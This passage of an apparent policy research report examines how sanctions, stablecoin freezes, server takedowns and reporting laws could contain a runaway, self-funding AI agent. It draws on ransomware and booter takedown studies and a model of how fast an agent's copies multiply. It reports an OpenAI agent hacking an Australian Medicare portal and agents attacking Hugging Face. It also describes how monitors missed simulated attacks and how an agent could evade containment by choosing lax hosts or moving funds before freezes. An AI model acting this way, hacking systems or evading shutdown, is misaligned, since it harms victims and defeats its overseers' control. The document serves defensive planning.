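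The trial court agreed with the Treasury that Tornado Cash was an organisation, that the contracts were property, and that the token holders' collective had an interest in them. It held that the collective had this interest because the contracts brought in revenue (BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* summarises the reasoning).

On 26 November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed this decision. Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) explains that the court held that the unchangeable contracts are not property because nobody can own them or exclude others from using them. Judge Willett called the Treasury's concerns about laundering "undeniably legitimate" but left it to Congress to update the law.

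The ruling concerned only contracts that nobody can change, and Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that contracts with an upgrade mechanism may still fall under OFAC's authority. The ruling also binds federal trial courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. But the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025 instead of continuing to defend the designation. One of the developers, Roman Semenov, stayed on the list as an individual.

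Criminal cases against the developers continued separately. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months. He appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Storm then asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

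Prosecutors argued that Storm and the other developers ran a business around the contracts, including the website, and profited from it. Someone who releases an agent and takes a share of its earnings could face a similar argument if the agent broke the law, even if they could no longer control it. The case offers much less guidance about a developer who publishes an agent's code and earns nothing from other people's copies.

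### The civil-liberties objection

The users who sued wanted privacy for ordinary reasons. Tyler Almeida had donated to Ukraine and feared that Russian hackers would trace the payment. Kevin Vitale had learned that someone had linked his crypto activity to his home address. On a public ledger, anyone who links a person to one wallet address may be able to see years of that person's spending. The users argued that the government should pursue the criminals who abused the mixer and leave the software alone. Civil-liberties groups added that code is a form of speech, and cited GitHub's removal of the project's code as a sign that the sanctions were discouraging lawful publication.

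The Treasury replied in September 2022 that Americans could still copy, publish and discuss the code, and that people with money in the pools could apply for a licence to withdraw it. GitHub restored the code soon afterwards. The licence helped less, because applicants had to give the government details of transactions they had wanted to keep private. The government justified the sanctions mainly by the scale of the harm, since North Korea uses stolen crypto to pay for weapons programmes. According to Willett's opinion, more than 65% of the crypto that North Korea stole in 2021 went through mixers. Nearly a quarter of all money sent to mixers in 2022 had ties to laundering, according to the same opinion, so a large majority had no known link to crime.

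Cristodaro and colleagues propose sanctioning particular addresses instead of a whole mixer. That would spare most lawful users, but thieves can create new addresses faster than a government can sanction them.

### Whether sanctions could reach an agent

The appeals court's reasoning would not protect an agent's money. The coins in a wallet look much more like property than Tornado Cash's pools do, because whoever holds the wallet's secret key can keep everyone else from spending them, while nobody can exclude others from the pools. The difficulty is finding a person to sanction, since OFAC's rules apply to individuals and organisations and an agent on its own is neither.

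| Who is behind the agent | Could the United States use sanctions? |
|---|---|
| A foreign owner involved in, say, hacking | Yes, against the owner and everything the owner holds |
| An American owner | Probably not under the 1977 Act, unless a foreigner has an interest in the money |
| A group that votes on what the agent does | Perhaps, if a court treats the group as an organisation and finds a foreign interest |
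| Nobody | Doubtful, because there is no person to name |

An agent that seems to have no owner may still be spending somebody's money. The coins might belong to a developer who lost the key, a dead owner's heirs or the victim of a theft. If any of these people is foreign, the Treasury could argue that a foreign national has an interest in the coins, but it would then be blocking the property of someone who may have done nothing wrong. The Treasury would also need a threat serious enough to count as a national emergency, and an agent that only pays its server bill would hardly qualify. Congress could write a law that covered agents directly.

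If the Treasury could legally list an agent's addresses, the listing would have some immediate effect. Circle says it waits to act until it is legally compelled, which a listing would do, and exchanges and x402 facilitators already screen for sanctioned addresses.

Sanctioning an agent's address might not work for long, because the agent could receive its next payment at a new one. When OFAC designates a person, the sanctions cover all that person's property, including wallets that investigators haven't found yet. If OFAC listed only addresses, without designating a person, it would have to update the list every time the agent switched to a new one.

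Publishing a list also warns whoever controls the addresses. *Censorship-Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus Mechanism* (Boss and Bodó, 2025) compared activity at Ethereum addresses before and after OFAC listed them. The average number of transactions rose from about 12 in the five days before listing to 26 in the five days after, but there was no significant difference over 50 days. Boss and Bodó suggest that owners may have been moving money out before companies applied the sanctions. Some of the extra transactions could also have been incoming payments, which the owner of an address can't prevent. Stablecoin issuers would do better to freeze an agent's coins before its addresses become public.

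The fall in use of Tornado Cash is a poor guide to how sanctions would affect an agent. A mixer hides each user's transactions among those of others, so it becomes less useful as people leave. An agent could keep running after 70% of hosts had turned it away, because it needs only one that will serve it. Unlike Tornado Cash, however, an agent has a host, which can disconnect it without determining who owns it.

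American prosecutors have another way to reach money without an identifiable owner. In a civil forfeiture case, they sue the property itself, such as the coins in a wallet, and anyone with a claim to it can come to court. This avoids the question of whether an agent is a person, but prosecutors have to connect the coins with a crime. Forfeiture would therefore work against an agent that had stolen its money, but not one that had earned it lawfully.

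## Takedowns of ransomware infrastructure and criminal hosting

Police and network companies have been disconnecting criminals' servers for almost two decades. Criminal activity usually fell sharply, then recovered within weeks or months. The takedown of the ransomware group LockBit did more lasting damage, probably because police exposed the people involved as well as seizing their servers.

### How a takedown works

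Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. Many gangs also steal the files and threaten to publish them. Gangs need servers to control the attack, negotiate with victims and host a "leak site" for the stolen data. They often get into a network through a botnet, a group of infected computers that take instructions from a control server.

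Investigators begin by finding the servers. They can infect a test computer and watch where it connects, buy the criminals' service themselves, or obtain records from a host. Before police seized dozens of attack-for-hire websites in December 2022, researchers tested the working sites every week and ranked them by size (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the Aftermath*), which let police target the largest.

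The police next need legal orders in each country that has a server, a domain name or a suspect. They try to act everywhere at once, because a gang that loses half its servers can move the rest within a day. In Europe, the agency Eurojust helps prosecutors synchronise their orders. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) dates the agency's support for the operation to 2022, about two years before the first public arrests and seizures. An international takedown is a very slow way to stop a single agent, since a host can switch off one customer within minutes of a complaint.

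| Target | Who acts | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Company that registered it | Visitors reach a police notice | The owner can register a new name the same day |
| Server | Host, or police with a warrant | The program stops, and police may get the data on the disk | Copies on other machines survive |
| Entire host | Network companies that carry its traffic | All its customers go offline | Lawful customers lose service too |

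### McColo and Emotet

McColo was a hosting company in California that housed the control servers of several of the largest spam botnets. On 11 November 2008, the two main companies that carried its traffic disconnected it, without needing a court order, after Brian Krebs, a Washington Post reporter, sent them evidence of abuse. Worldwide spam volume fell by about two-thirds almost immediately, and some estimates were higher. By late March 2009, Google's email-filtering service was again measuring as much spam as before the disconnection.

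The disconnection left the computers infected, and they kept looking for instructions. A few days later McColo briefly got back online through another network company, and the operators of at least one botnet used those hours to direct their infected computers to a new control server. This let the botnet recover without reinfecting the computers.

Police avoided that problem with Emotet, a botnet that spread by email and whose operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over its servers and redirected the infected computers to machines under police control. German police then used that connection to send the computers an update that removed Emotet in April.

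Emotet disappeared for nearly ten months. In November 2021, computers infected with TrickBot, another gang's malware, began installing a new version of Emotet. By March 2022 the security company Check Point again ranked Emotet as the most widespread malware. The police had removed the software from victims' computers, but somebody still had the code and a partner willing to distribute it. Even so, the clean-up probably helps explain why Emotet took longer to recover than the spam business did after McColo.

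### LockBit

LockBit's developers rented their ransomware to other criminals, called affiliates, who broke into victims' networks and shared the ransom. According to the UK government, LockBit was responsible for a quarter of ransomware attacks worldwide in 2023. In February 2024 agencies from 12 countries acted against the group in Operation Cronos. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), which led the operation, says it entered the group's systems, copied its data, took control and locked the criminals out. The authorities seized 34 servers, more than 1,000 keys for unlocking victims' files, cryptocurrency wallets and the control panel that affiliates used, according to Computing's *Lockbit takedown coordinator wins OBE in New Year honours*.

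LockBit restored its infrastructure within days of the takedown, the HIPAA Journal reports. *Inside LockBit* (2025) cites a Chainalysis estimate that the group's revenue still fell by almost 80%, which suggests that most of the damage came from something other than the loss of servers.

The data police copied probably hurt LockBit more than the loss of its servers did. The NCA posted messages on LockBit's leak site and promised to name the group's leader. In May 2024 it identified him as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and Britain, the United States and Australia sanctioned him. The sanctions gave victims a legal reason not to pay LockBit, since doing so might be a violation.

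Police also gave victims reasons not to pay. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports that LockBit didn't routinely delete stolen data after victims paid, and that some of the keys it supplied failed to unlock files. Up to 114 affiliates had paid to use LockBit without ever earning a ransom, and police now had information about all 194 affiliates in LockBit's records, which could discourage other criminals from joining.

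The NCA reported that average monthly attacks in Britain fell by 73%, but the figure covers less than three months and comes from the agency that ran the operation. The NCA also compared the 194 affiliates with 69 who were active after the takedown. This exaggerates the fall, because the 194 include everyone identified up to February 2024, and only 148 of them had built an attack. The revenue estimate is stronger evidence because it covers a longer period and measures money that LockBit received.

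LockBit eventually recovered part of its business. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) counted 163 new victims on LockBit's leak site in the first quarter of 2026, making it the fourth-largest group. Its share of all listed victims was about 8%, roughly a third of its former share, though the two shares measure slightly different things. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that LockBit then listed fewer victims each quarter and had dropped out of the top ten by the third. Competition may explain this later decline just as well as police action in 2024 does.

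LockBit's leak site is also an unreliable record of its attacks. The NCA found that after the takedown, the group relisted old victims and took credit for attacks made with other gangs' ransomware. Researchers who count victims from leak sites can therefore overestimate how quickly a group has recovered.

### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame is a continuing international campaign against the malware that gives ransomware gangs their first access to a network. Its announcement *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* and the earlier announcements on the same site cover the phases up to June 2026. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) covers the latest phase.

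| Phase | Servers | Domains | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 100 | More than 2,000 | Four arrests |
| May 2025 | About 300 | 650 | Arrest warrants for 20 people |
| November 2025 | 1,025 | 20 | One arrest |
| June 2026 | 326 | 142 | Crypto worth €41 million restricted |
| November 2026 | 235 | 257 | Stolen logins of 6.4 million victims found |

These numbers measure how much the authorities took, not how much crime fell. A gang that loses 100 cheap rented servers may replace them all for a few hundred dollars.

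Several targets came back. The May 2025 phase was partly aimed at groups that had re-emerged after the takedowns a year earlier. DanaBot, which police hit in that phase, had resurfaced by November, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. The Dutch police announcement *Operation Endgame* describes the June 2026 action against the malware Amadey and StealC as taking them down "again". In November the authorities dismantled another 102 StealC servers. It is unclear whether StealC's operators had rebuilt these or police had missed them in June.

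The trade in access to victims' networks doesn't seem to have shrunk much either. Ransomware gangs often buy access from specialised brokers, whose crypto income stayed about the same in 2025, at $14 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. This makes a large effect from Endgame less likely, but it doesn't rule out any effect, because brokers might have sold less access at higher prices if Endgame had made it scarce.

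Police have continued to clean up victims' machines, as they did with Emotet. In June they cleaned 14,971 infected websites that were spreading the malware SocGholish, and in November another 681 linked to Gootloader. Cleaning up should slow the criminals' recovery more than seizing servers alone, because they must infect new websites as well as rent new machines.

### Why falling ransom payments are hard to explain

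Chainalysis estimates yearly ransom payments by adding up the crypto that reached addresses it has linked to ransomware. It usually raises each estimate after identifying more of the criminals' addresses. The figures for 2024 and 2025 below come from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, and the older ones from Chainalysis's earlier annual reports.

| Year | First estimate | Later estimate |
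|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $602 million | $983 million |
| 2022 | $457 million | $567 million |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million |
| 2025 | $820 million | May pass $900 million |

The widely reported 8% fall in ransomware payments in 2025 comes from comparing the first estimate for 2025 with a revised estimate for 2024. The first estimates for the two years differ by less than 1%, so payments were probably about level. Payments fell more in 2024, by about 29% according to later estimates.

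Takedowns plausibly explain part of the fall in ransomware payments in 2024. Police disrupted LockBit in February, and BlackCat, another leading group, shut down in March after apparently keeping a $22 million ransom that it should have shared with an affiliate. But payments had also fallen sharply in 2022 and then doubled in 2023, so a large change in one year is not unusual.

Victims have also become less willing to pay. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, reports in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that the share of its clients who paid reached a record low in the second quarter of 2026. Threats to publish stolen data seem to be losing their effect. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that nearly 25% of victims paid in a 2021 campaign that relied on such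 threats, when many companies saw payment as a practical way to make the problem go away. A much smaller share paid in later campaigns. Better backups could also reduce payments, because a company that can restore its files doesn't need to buy a decryption key.

If takedowns were the main reason payments fell, attacks should have fallen too. *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) reports that researchers at Nord Security believe takedowns reduced attacks in 2025. But claimed attacks rose by 50% that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's account of the Chainalysis study, and Check Point counted a record number of victims in the last quarter. If claimed attacks rose by 50% while total payments fell by 8%, payments per claimed attack would have fallen by about 39%.

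Counts of attacks are also flawed, because gangs mostly list victims who haven't paid. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 companies each year and list every company that refuses to pay. If the share that pays falls from 40% to 25%, the number listed rises from 600 to 750, even though the number of attacks stays the same. Some of the reported rise in attacks could therefore come from more victims refusing to pay.

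The market has also become more fragmented. Check Point counted 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter it has measured. These were spread across 117 groups, and the ten largest accounted for 49% of the victims, down from 71% in the first quarter. Disputes among criminals contribute to this, and takedowns of large groups may have too. Nord Security's researchers believe the founder of The Gentlemen, now one of the two largest groups, used to work with its rival Qilin and left after an argument over an unpaid share. He attracted former colleagues by offering them 90% of each ransom.

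### Services that sell denial-of-service attacks

Researchers have measured the effects of takedowns most carefully for "booters", websites that sell subscriptions to denial-of-service attacks for as little as a few dollars a month. These attacks send so much traffic to a website or home connection that it stops working. Many booters send their traffic through badly configured computers that multiply it, so researchers can count attacks by running decoy computers that appear to have this weakness.

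In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues examined five years of these attacks, using a network of typically about 65 decoys and the attack totals that booters published on their own sites. They used the long-term trend and the time of year to estimate how many attacks to expect each week, then tested whether the number fell after each police action.

Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect, and closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. Wider disruption had a longer effect. When a large hacking forum closed its section for booters in October 2016, attacks were lower worldwide for 13 weeks. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains and authorities announced three arrests, after which attacks were about a third lower for at least ten weeks.

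*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied the same seizures using five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. It also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter quickly returned under a new domain. The agreement makes the result more convincing because this study used real network traffic rather than decoys.

Advertising worked surprisingly well. For six months from December 2017, the NCA paid for search adverts warning people in Britain that these attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues report that the adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, and that attacks on British targets stayed flat while attacks elsewhere rose. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped.

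Vu and colleagues studied a larger operation. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. They used a method similar to Collier and colleagues' and compared four data sources. The last column below is calculated from their regression results. A coefficient *b* corresponds to a change of *e^b* − 1, so −0.499 means a fall of 39%.

| Source | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Raw change | Change in the model |
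|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | −44% | −39% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | −50% | −43% |
| Netscout, a security company (attack type typical of booters) | 100,000 | 70,000 | −30% | −16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | −18% | −13% |

All four falls were statistically significant, but their sizes are uncertain. For the Hopscotch decoys, the data are consistent with a fall of 3% to 62%. The seizures also came just before Christmas, when attacks often decline anyway. Two of the four sources had shown a significant fall at Christmas 2021 without any takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the measured effect as an upper limit and summarise it as a reduction of 20% to 40%.

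The reduction lasted at most about six weeks. Vu and colleagues say recovery was about as fast after the 2018 seizures, although Collier and colleagues had reported an effect lasting at least ten weeks. The studies may differ because they define recovery differently.

Individual booters did worse than the market as a whole. Of the 48 seized in December 2022, 23 never returned. The other 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, but their new sites received 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. The number of attacks still recovered, partly because new, smaller booters opened. The two largest booters, which claimed more than half of all attacks, had also survived.

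On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters. All 11 returned, half of them within 42 hours, and attacks did not fall measurably. Nine of the 11 had also lost a domain the previous December, and their median time between registering a new domain and having a working site was one hour. This is partly a selection effect, because operators who gave up easily had already left, and repeated takedowns can look less effective when they target the most determined ones.

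Some operators quit out of fear. The day after the December seizures, one wrote on Telegram that police action had made the business too risky, and another later tried to sell the source code. The NCA also ran fake booters that collected users' details before showing them a warning. Discussions on hacking forums suggest that users came to think arrest was more likely, even though the number of attacks recovered.

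### Looking for chokepoints at a criminal host

"Bulletproof hosting" companies attract criminals by promising to ignore complaints. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) examines one of them, MaxiDed, using databases that police seized when they shut it down in 2018. The researchers could see its suppliers, customers and finances, and looked for companies that could have stopped it by refusing to do business with it.

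Researchers found few chokepoints among the suppliers of MaxiDed, a criminal hosting business. MaxiDed was a marketplace for servers that ultimately came from hundreds of ordinary hosting companies, so if one refused to supply it, many others could take its place. Trend Micro's *The Hacker Infrastructure and Underground Hosting* also describes many criminal hosts as resellers that own no machines.

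MaxiDed's very thin profit margins were a more promising weakness. If a host spends $90 for every $100 it earns, an 11% increase in its costs would remove its profit. More expensive payment services, or having to replace servers more often, might close such a business even if nobody could cut off its supplies. The other option was to take down the marketplace, as police did.

Vu and colleagues note that PayPal closed accounts connected with booters in 2017, which sharply reduced the booters' revenue but also prompted them to switch to crypto. An agent that already pays in crypto would not need to switch.

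The MaxiDed study suggests that an agent renting from a criminal reseller may still be running in an ordinary company's data centre. That company could disconnect the machine even if the reseller ignored every complaint. But it would first need to identify the machine, and its records would list the reseller as the customer, not the agent.

### The 2025 sanctions on criminal hosts

In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian hosting provider that had supplied LockBit affiliates. Within days, Dutch police took 127 of its servers in Amsterdam offline. The seizure immediately removed machines that customers were already using, which sanctions alone would not have done.

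The United States sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza Group, in July. Within weeks, Aeza began moving internet addresses to a different company's network. The American and British governments responded about four months later, in November, by sanctioning Hypercore, a British company they described as a front for Aeza.

On the same day in November, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, a third Russian host, along with related companies and some of the people who ran them. Sanctioning the related companies made it harder for Media Land to continue under one of their names. What the firm did next is less clear.

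The Record lists the measures against all three hosts among the law enforcement successes that Chainalysis credited with limiting ransomware in 2025. But claimed attacks still rose that year, and the effect of sanctioning hosts is hard to separate from the effects of Endgame and of victims refusing to pay. The argument for targeting hosts is that many criminal groups share them, so losing one could disrupt several groups at once.

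Another case suggests that sanctions work better when police can also reach the machines. The European Union sanctioned Stark Industries, a host with links to Russian cyberattacks, in May 2025. According to NameOcean's *When a Rebrand Isn't Enough*, the business kept going for about a year by rebranding, until Dutch investigators dismantled it in raids in May 2026.

### What may carry over to agents

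All these cases involved criminals who could start again after losing their machines, so we can only infer how far the results apply to AI agents.

The technical part of a ransomware takedown carries over most directly to AI agents. Police with a warrant can seize an agent's server as they would a ransomware gang's. The disk may contain the agent's wallet key, its records and the locations of any other copies of the agent, unless protected hardware keeps these secret. As with LockBit, it may therefore be worth copying the data before shutting the server down, if the agent isn't doing serious harm in the meantime. But police would need a legal basis for the seizure, and they may not have one if the agent has done nothing except pay its bills.

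An AI agent with no copy or backup elsewhere may be much easier to eliminate than a ransomware gang. LockBit's developers still knew how to run their business after losing their servers, and could rent new ones. The agent would lose everything if police seized its only machine, and could run again only if it had an owner to restart it.

The chance of success falls quickly the more copies the agent has. Suppose police have a 90% chance of finding each copy and the searches are independent. They would find all the copies 59% of the time if there were five, but only 12% if there were 20. In practice, the searches would probably not be independent, since the records on one copy might lead police to the rest.

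A surviving copy of an AI agent might rebuild faster than any criminal group. The booter operators who had previously lost a domain needed about an hour to set up a site at a new one. An agent could rent a server and install itself in minutes if it had money, a stored copy of its program and a host willing to accept it. Unlike a person, it would also be available at any hour.

The number of an agent's copies grows or shrinks depending on how quickly defenders find them. Suppose the number would grow by 10% a day without removals. If defenders remove 20% a day, it falls by a net 10% a day, to about 4% of its starting level after a month. If they remove 5% a day, it more than quadruples in a month. These rates are invented, but an operation that takes two years to prepare would be too slow against copies that multiply this fast. Each copy also has to pay for a server, so limited funds would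 slow the growth unless the copies earned money or stole compute.

However, an agent may behave more predictably than a person. Copies might use the same software, install it in the same order and pay for servers on the same schedule. Once investigators recognised the pattern, they could ask hosts to look for it. But lawful owners may run copies of the same open-source agent, and a search based on the software alone would find those too. To avoid shutting down the wrong machines, investigators would need something specific to the runaway agent, such as its wallet address.

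Defenders can also automate their work. *Wie Ermittler mithilfe von KI 200 Server von Cyberkriminellen lahmlegen konnten* (Schurter, 2026) reports that investigators used AI to help disable more than 200 servers in the June 2026 phase of Endgame. AI may speed up server mapping much more than it speeds up court orders, so legal procedures could become the main source of delay.

The fear and distrust that damaged LockBit would probably have less effect on an agent. An agent can't go to prison, exposure does it little harm if it has no reputation to protect, and an agent working alone has no affiliates who might stop trusting it. It might consider the risk of a shutdown when it plans, but there is no evidence that it would change its behavior in response to police warnings, as some booter operators did.

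The law can still deter people around the agent, such as a developer who collects part of its income, a reseller who supplies its inference, or a host that ignores complaints. In a follow-up to the first Endgame phase, police used a seized database to trace customers of the Smokeloader botnet, and questioned or arrested several. An agent's payment records could similarly lead police to people who knowingly helped it. This approach would fail only if nobody was knowingly helping, in which case ordinary suppliers might be willing to cut the agent off once they learned what it was.

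The booters that returned after takedowns lost most of their visitors because customers could not find the new sites or had become wary. An agent that pays its rent from savings needs no customers, so moving to a new server would cost it little beyond the rent. An agent that sells a service under a known name could lose its income as the booters did, even if police never found its new server.

Takedowns may still work better against agents than the quick recovery of spam and denial-of-service attacks suggests. Those markets recovered partly because customers still wanted the service and other criminals could supply it. If police remove every copy of one runaway agent, other agents have no particular reason to replace it. The 23 booters that never came back are therefore a better comparison than the six-week recovery in the number of attacks, although the booters' owners chose to quit and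 an agent might keep trying.

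## Using several chokepoints at once

An agent's copies survive as a group if new ones start faster than old ones disappear. Qu and colleagues make this the test of their third level of independence, where an agent no longer relies on one machine. Identity checks slow the start of new copies, disconnections and revoked keys remove existing ones sooner, and a freeze can do both. Measures that are each too weak to stop an agent may therefore stop it when combined.

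### How fast copies multiply

Let *s* be the number of new copies that each running copy starts per day, and *t* the share of running copies that stop each day. If a copy lasts 20 days on average, *t* is 1/20, or 0.05. The number of copies grows at a rate of *s* − *t* per day. It doubles in 0.693/(*s* − *t*) days, or halves in 0.693/(*t* − *s*) days if *t* is larger. The figures below are illustrative, because nobody has measured either rate for a real agent.

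| Example | *s* | *t* | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy funds a new one every 10 days and lasts 20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Doubles in about 14 days |
| Copies last only 5 days | 0.10 | 0.20 | Halves in about 7 days |
| All copies move to hosts where they last 60 days | 0.10 | 0.017 | Doubles in about 8 days |
| Identity checks block half of purchases, copies last 20 days | 0.05 | 0.05 | Stays level |
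| Identity checks block half of purchases, copies last 10 days | 0.05 | 0.10 | Halves in about 14 days |

In the second example, faster removal makes the number of copies shrink instead of grow. Displacement undoes this in the third, because strict hosts have no effect once the agent stops renting from them. In the last example, blocking half of purchases would only hold the number level, as would cutting a copy's life to 10 days, but doing both makes it shrink.

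If some hosts are slow to act, the strict ones must receive a very large share of new copies to stop an agent from spreading. Suppose each copy starts another every 10 days on average, strict hosts remove a copy after 5 days on average and lax ones after 60, and 80% of new copies start at strict hosts. The average copy then lasts 16 days and starts 1.6 others, so the number still grows. Strict hosts would need to receive about 91% of new copies to stop the growth, and an agent that noticed the difference would choose the lax hosts. Freezing the agent's funds works wherever its copies run, so it is a useful addition to hosts' checks.

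### Where the model could be wrong

The examples with identity checks assume that a copy loses its whole ten-day turn when a host refuses its purchase. If the copy could try another host an hour later with the same money, blocking half of its attempts would barely slow it, so the checks would need to cover nearly all hosts.

The examples also assume that each copy earns enough to pay for the next. The agent with $6,000 and no income in the earlier example could pay for a total of 120 days of running, split among all its copies. If the number of copies doubled every 14 days, the money would run out after about 39 days, with seven copies running. An agent that relies on a deposit therefore runs out of money sooner if it copies itself, unless the copies start to earn.

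Luck matters when there are only a few copies. In the first example, a single copy and its descendants have a 50% chance of dying out (*t* divided by *s*), even though the number of copies grows on average. With five copies, the chance that all the lines die out is about 3%. Removing copies early is much more effective than removing the same number later.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use essentially the same equation, mainly for agents that break into computers to run more agents. They point out that both rates could change with population size. Growth might slow as usable machines become scarce or a larger group attracts more attention. It might also speed up, because agents that share discoveries could succeed more often than agents working alone.

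If cooperation helps enough, there is a critical number of agents, below which the group shrinks and above which it grows. An operation that missed a few copies could still succeed, since those copies would tend to die out. But one that started too late could fail even if it removed many more. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy and don't claim to predict real populations. Copies that buy their compute might also gain less from cooperation than copies that steal it, since renting a server is simpler than breaking into one.

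### Who can order each cut

| Who decides | What they can cut | What they need | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host or model company | The server, or the account and its keys | A reason under their own terms | Minutes, once they know the account |
| Tether | USDT at an address | Their own judgement, usually after a request | Under an hour in the Binance theft |
| Circle | USDC at an address | By their stated policy, a legal order | Under an hour in the Binance theft, otherwise as long as the order takes |
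| Court | Any of these, at companies within the court's reach | A case, and someone entitled to bring it | A day or so in an emergency, often months |
| Sanctions office | Americans' dealings with a person or their property | A foreign threat, and a person or foreign interest to name | Immediate once published, after long preparation |
| Police in another country | Servers there | A request from abroad and usually a local order | Weeks to years |

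A company enforcing its own terms of service can act fastest because it needs nobody's permission. It may also be the only party with grounds to act if the agent has broken no law. But each company controls only one chokepoint, and acting there can warn the agent. If a host disconnects one copy of the agent first, another copy with the same wallet key can move the money before the token's issuer freezes it.

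Unless the agent is doing serious harm, it would be better to freeze the money first, copy the disk, and then disconnect the servers and revoke the keys within the same hour.

Nobody can direct all of this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same gap for agents that work across several organisations, where no party can enforce a shutdown once copies have spread. It suggests that whoever deploys an agent should limit its resources, total spending and number of copies beforehand. Such limits work well for careful owners, but they do not help if the agent holds its own wallet key and the limit exists only in software it can change.

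### Reporting deadlines and the Medicare breach

None of these companies or authorities can act until somebody tells them about the agent. California's SB 53 gives frontier model developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours. In the first example above, the number of copies would grow by about 16% in 72 hours and slightly more than double in 15 days.

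Those deadlines only start when the developer discovers the incident, and discovery can take much longer than reporting. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes one case. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented this by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of agent runs.

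On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and he said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

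The email came 83 days after the breach. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have brought it forward by 26 days, and a 15-day deadline by 14. Neither would have shortened the 54 days between the breach and 12 August. At the growth rate in the first example, one copy would become about 63 in 83 days.

The state laws might not have required a report. SB 53 counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and this breach caused neither. The reports also go to state officials, who would still have to find and persuade the right host or token issuer, or in this case warn another country's government.

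A self-funding agent could take even longer to discover. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in records of its own agents' activity. If an agent runs a downloaded model on a rented server, the model's developer has no such records and may never learn that the agent exists. The first report would probably come from a victim, the owner or the host, and these reporting laws don't cover them.

### Plans for a runaway agent

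No government or AI company appears to have published a plan for who would contact a runaway agent's host, model company and token issuer, and in what order. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that very little work addresses what to do after an AI system starts operating outside human control, and proposes a framework for containing and neutralising it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, had already argued for emergency protocols. No agency has to follow these researchers' proposals.

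According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for monitoring and prevention. This is a step towards treating AI failures as emergencies, but it leaves much to be decided, including who would contact the hosting provider.

AI companies have procedures for agents on their own systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes OpenAI's procedures, which the company overhauled after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a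 day before the Hugging Face breach. The company made that judgement after studying the breach, so it is weak evidence that the system would catch a future incident in time.

Anthropic's published tests of its monitors, which ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each, are less encouraging. Half of the attacks got past the monitors all ten times, and only eight were caught every time. Staff can't pause an agent within 30 minutes unless the monitors alert them.

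Salesforce's MuleSoft business sells an "Agent Kill Switch", which blocks the credentials an agent needs. An operator can use it to stop one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account. Like the laboratories' procedures, it works on agents inside systems that the operator controls. It could stop an agent that depends on company logins, but not one that pays for its own server and runs a downloaded model.

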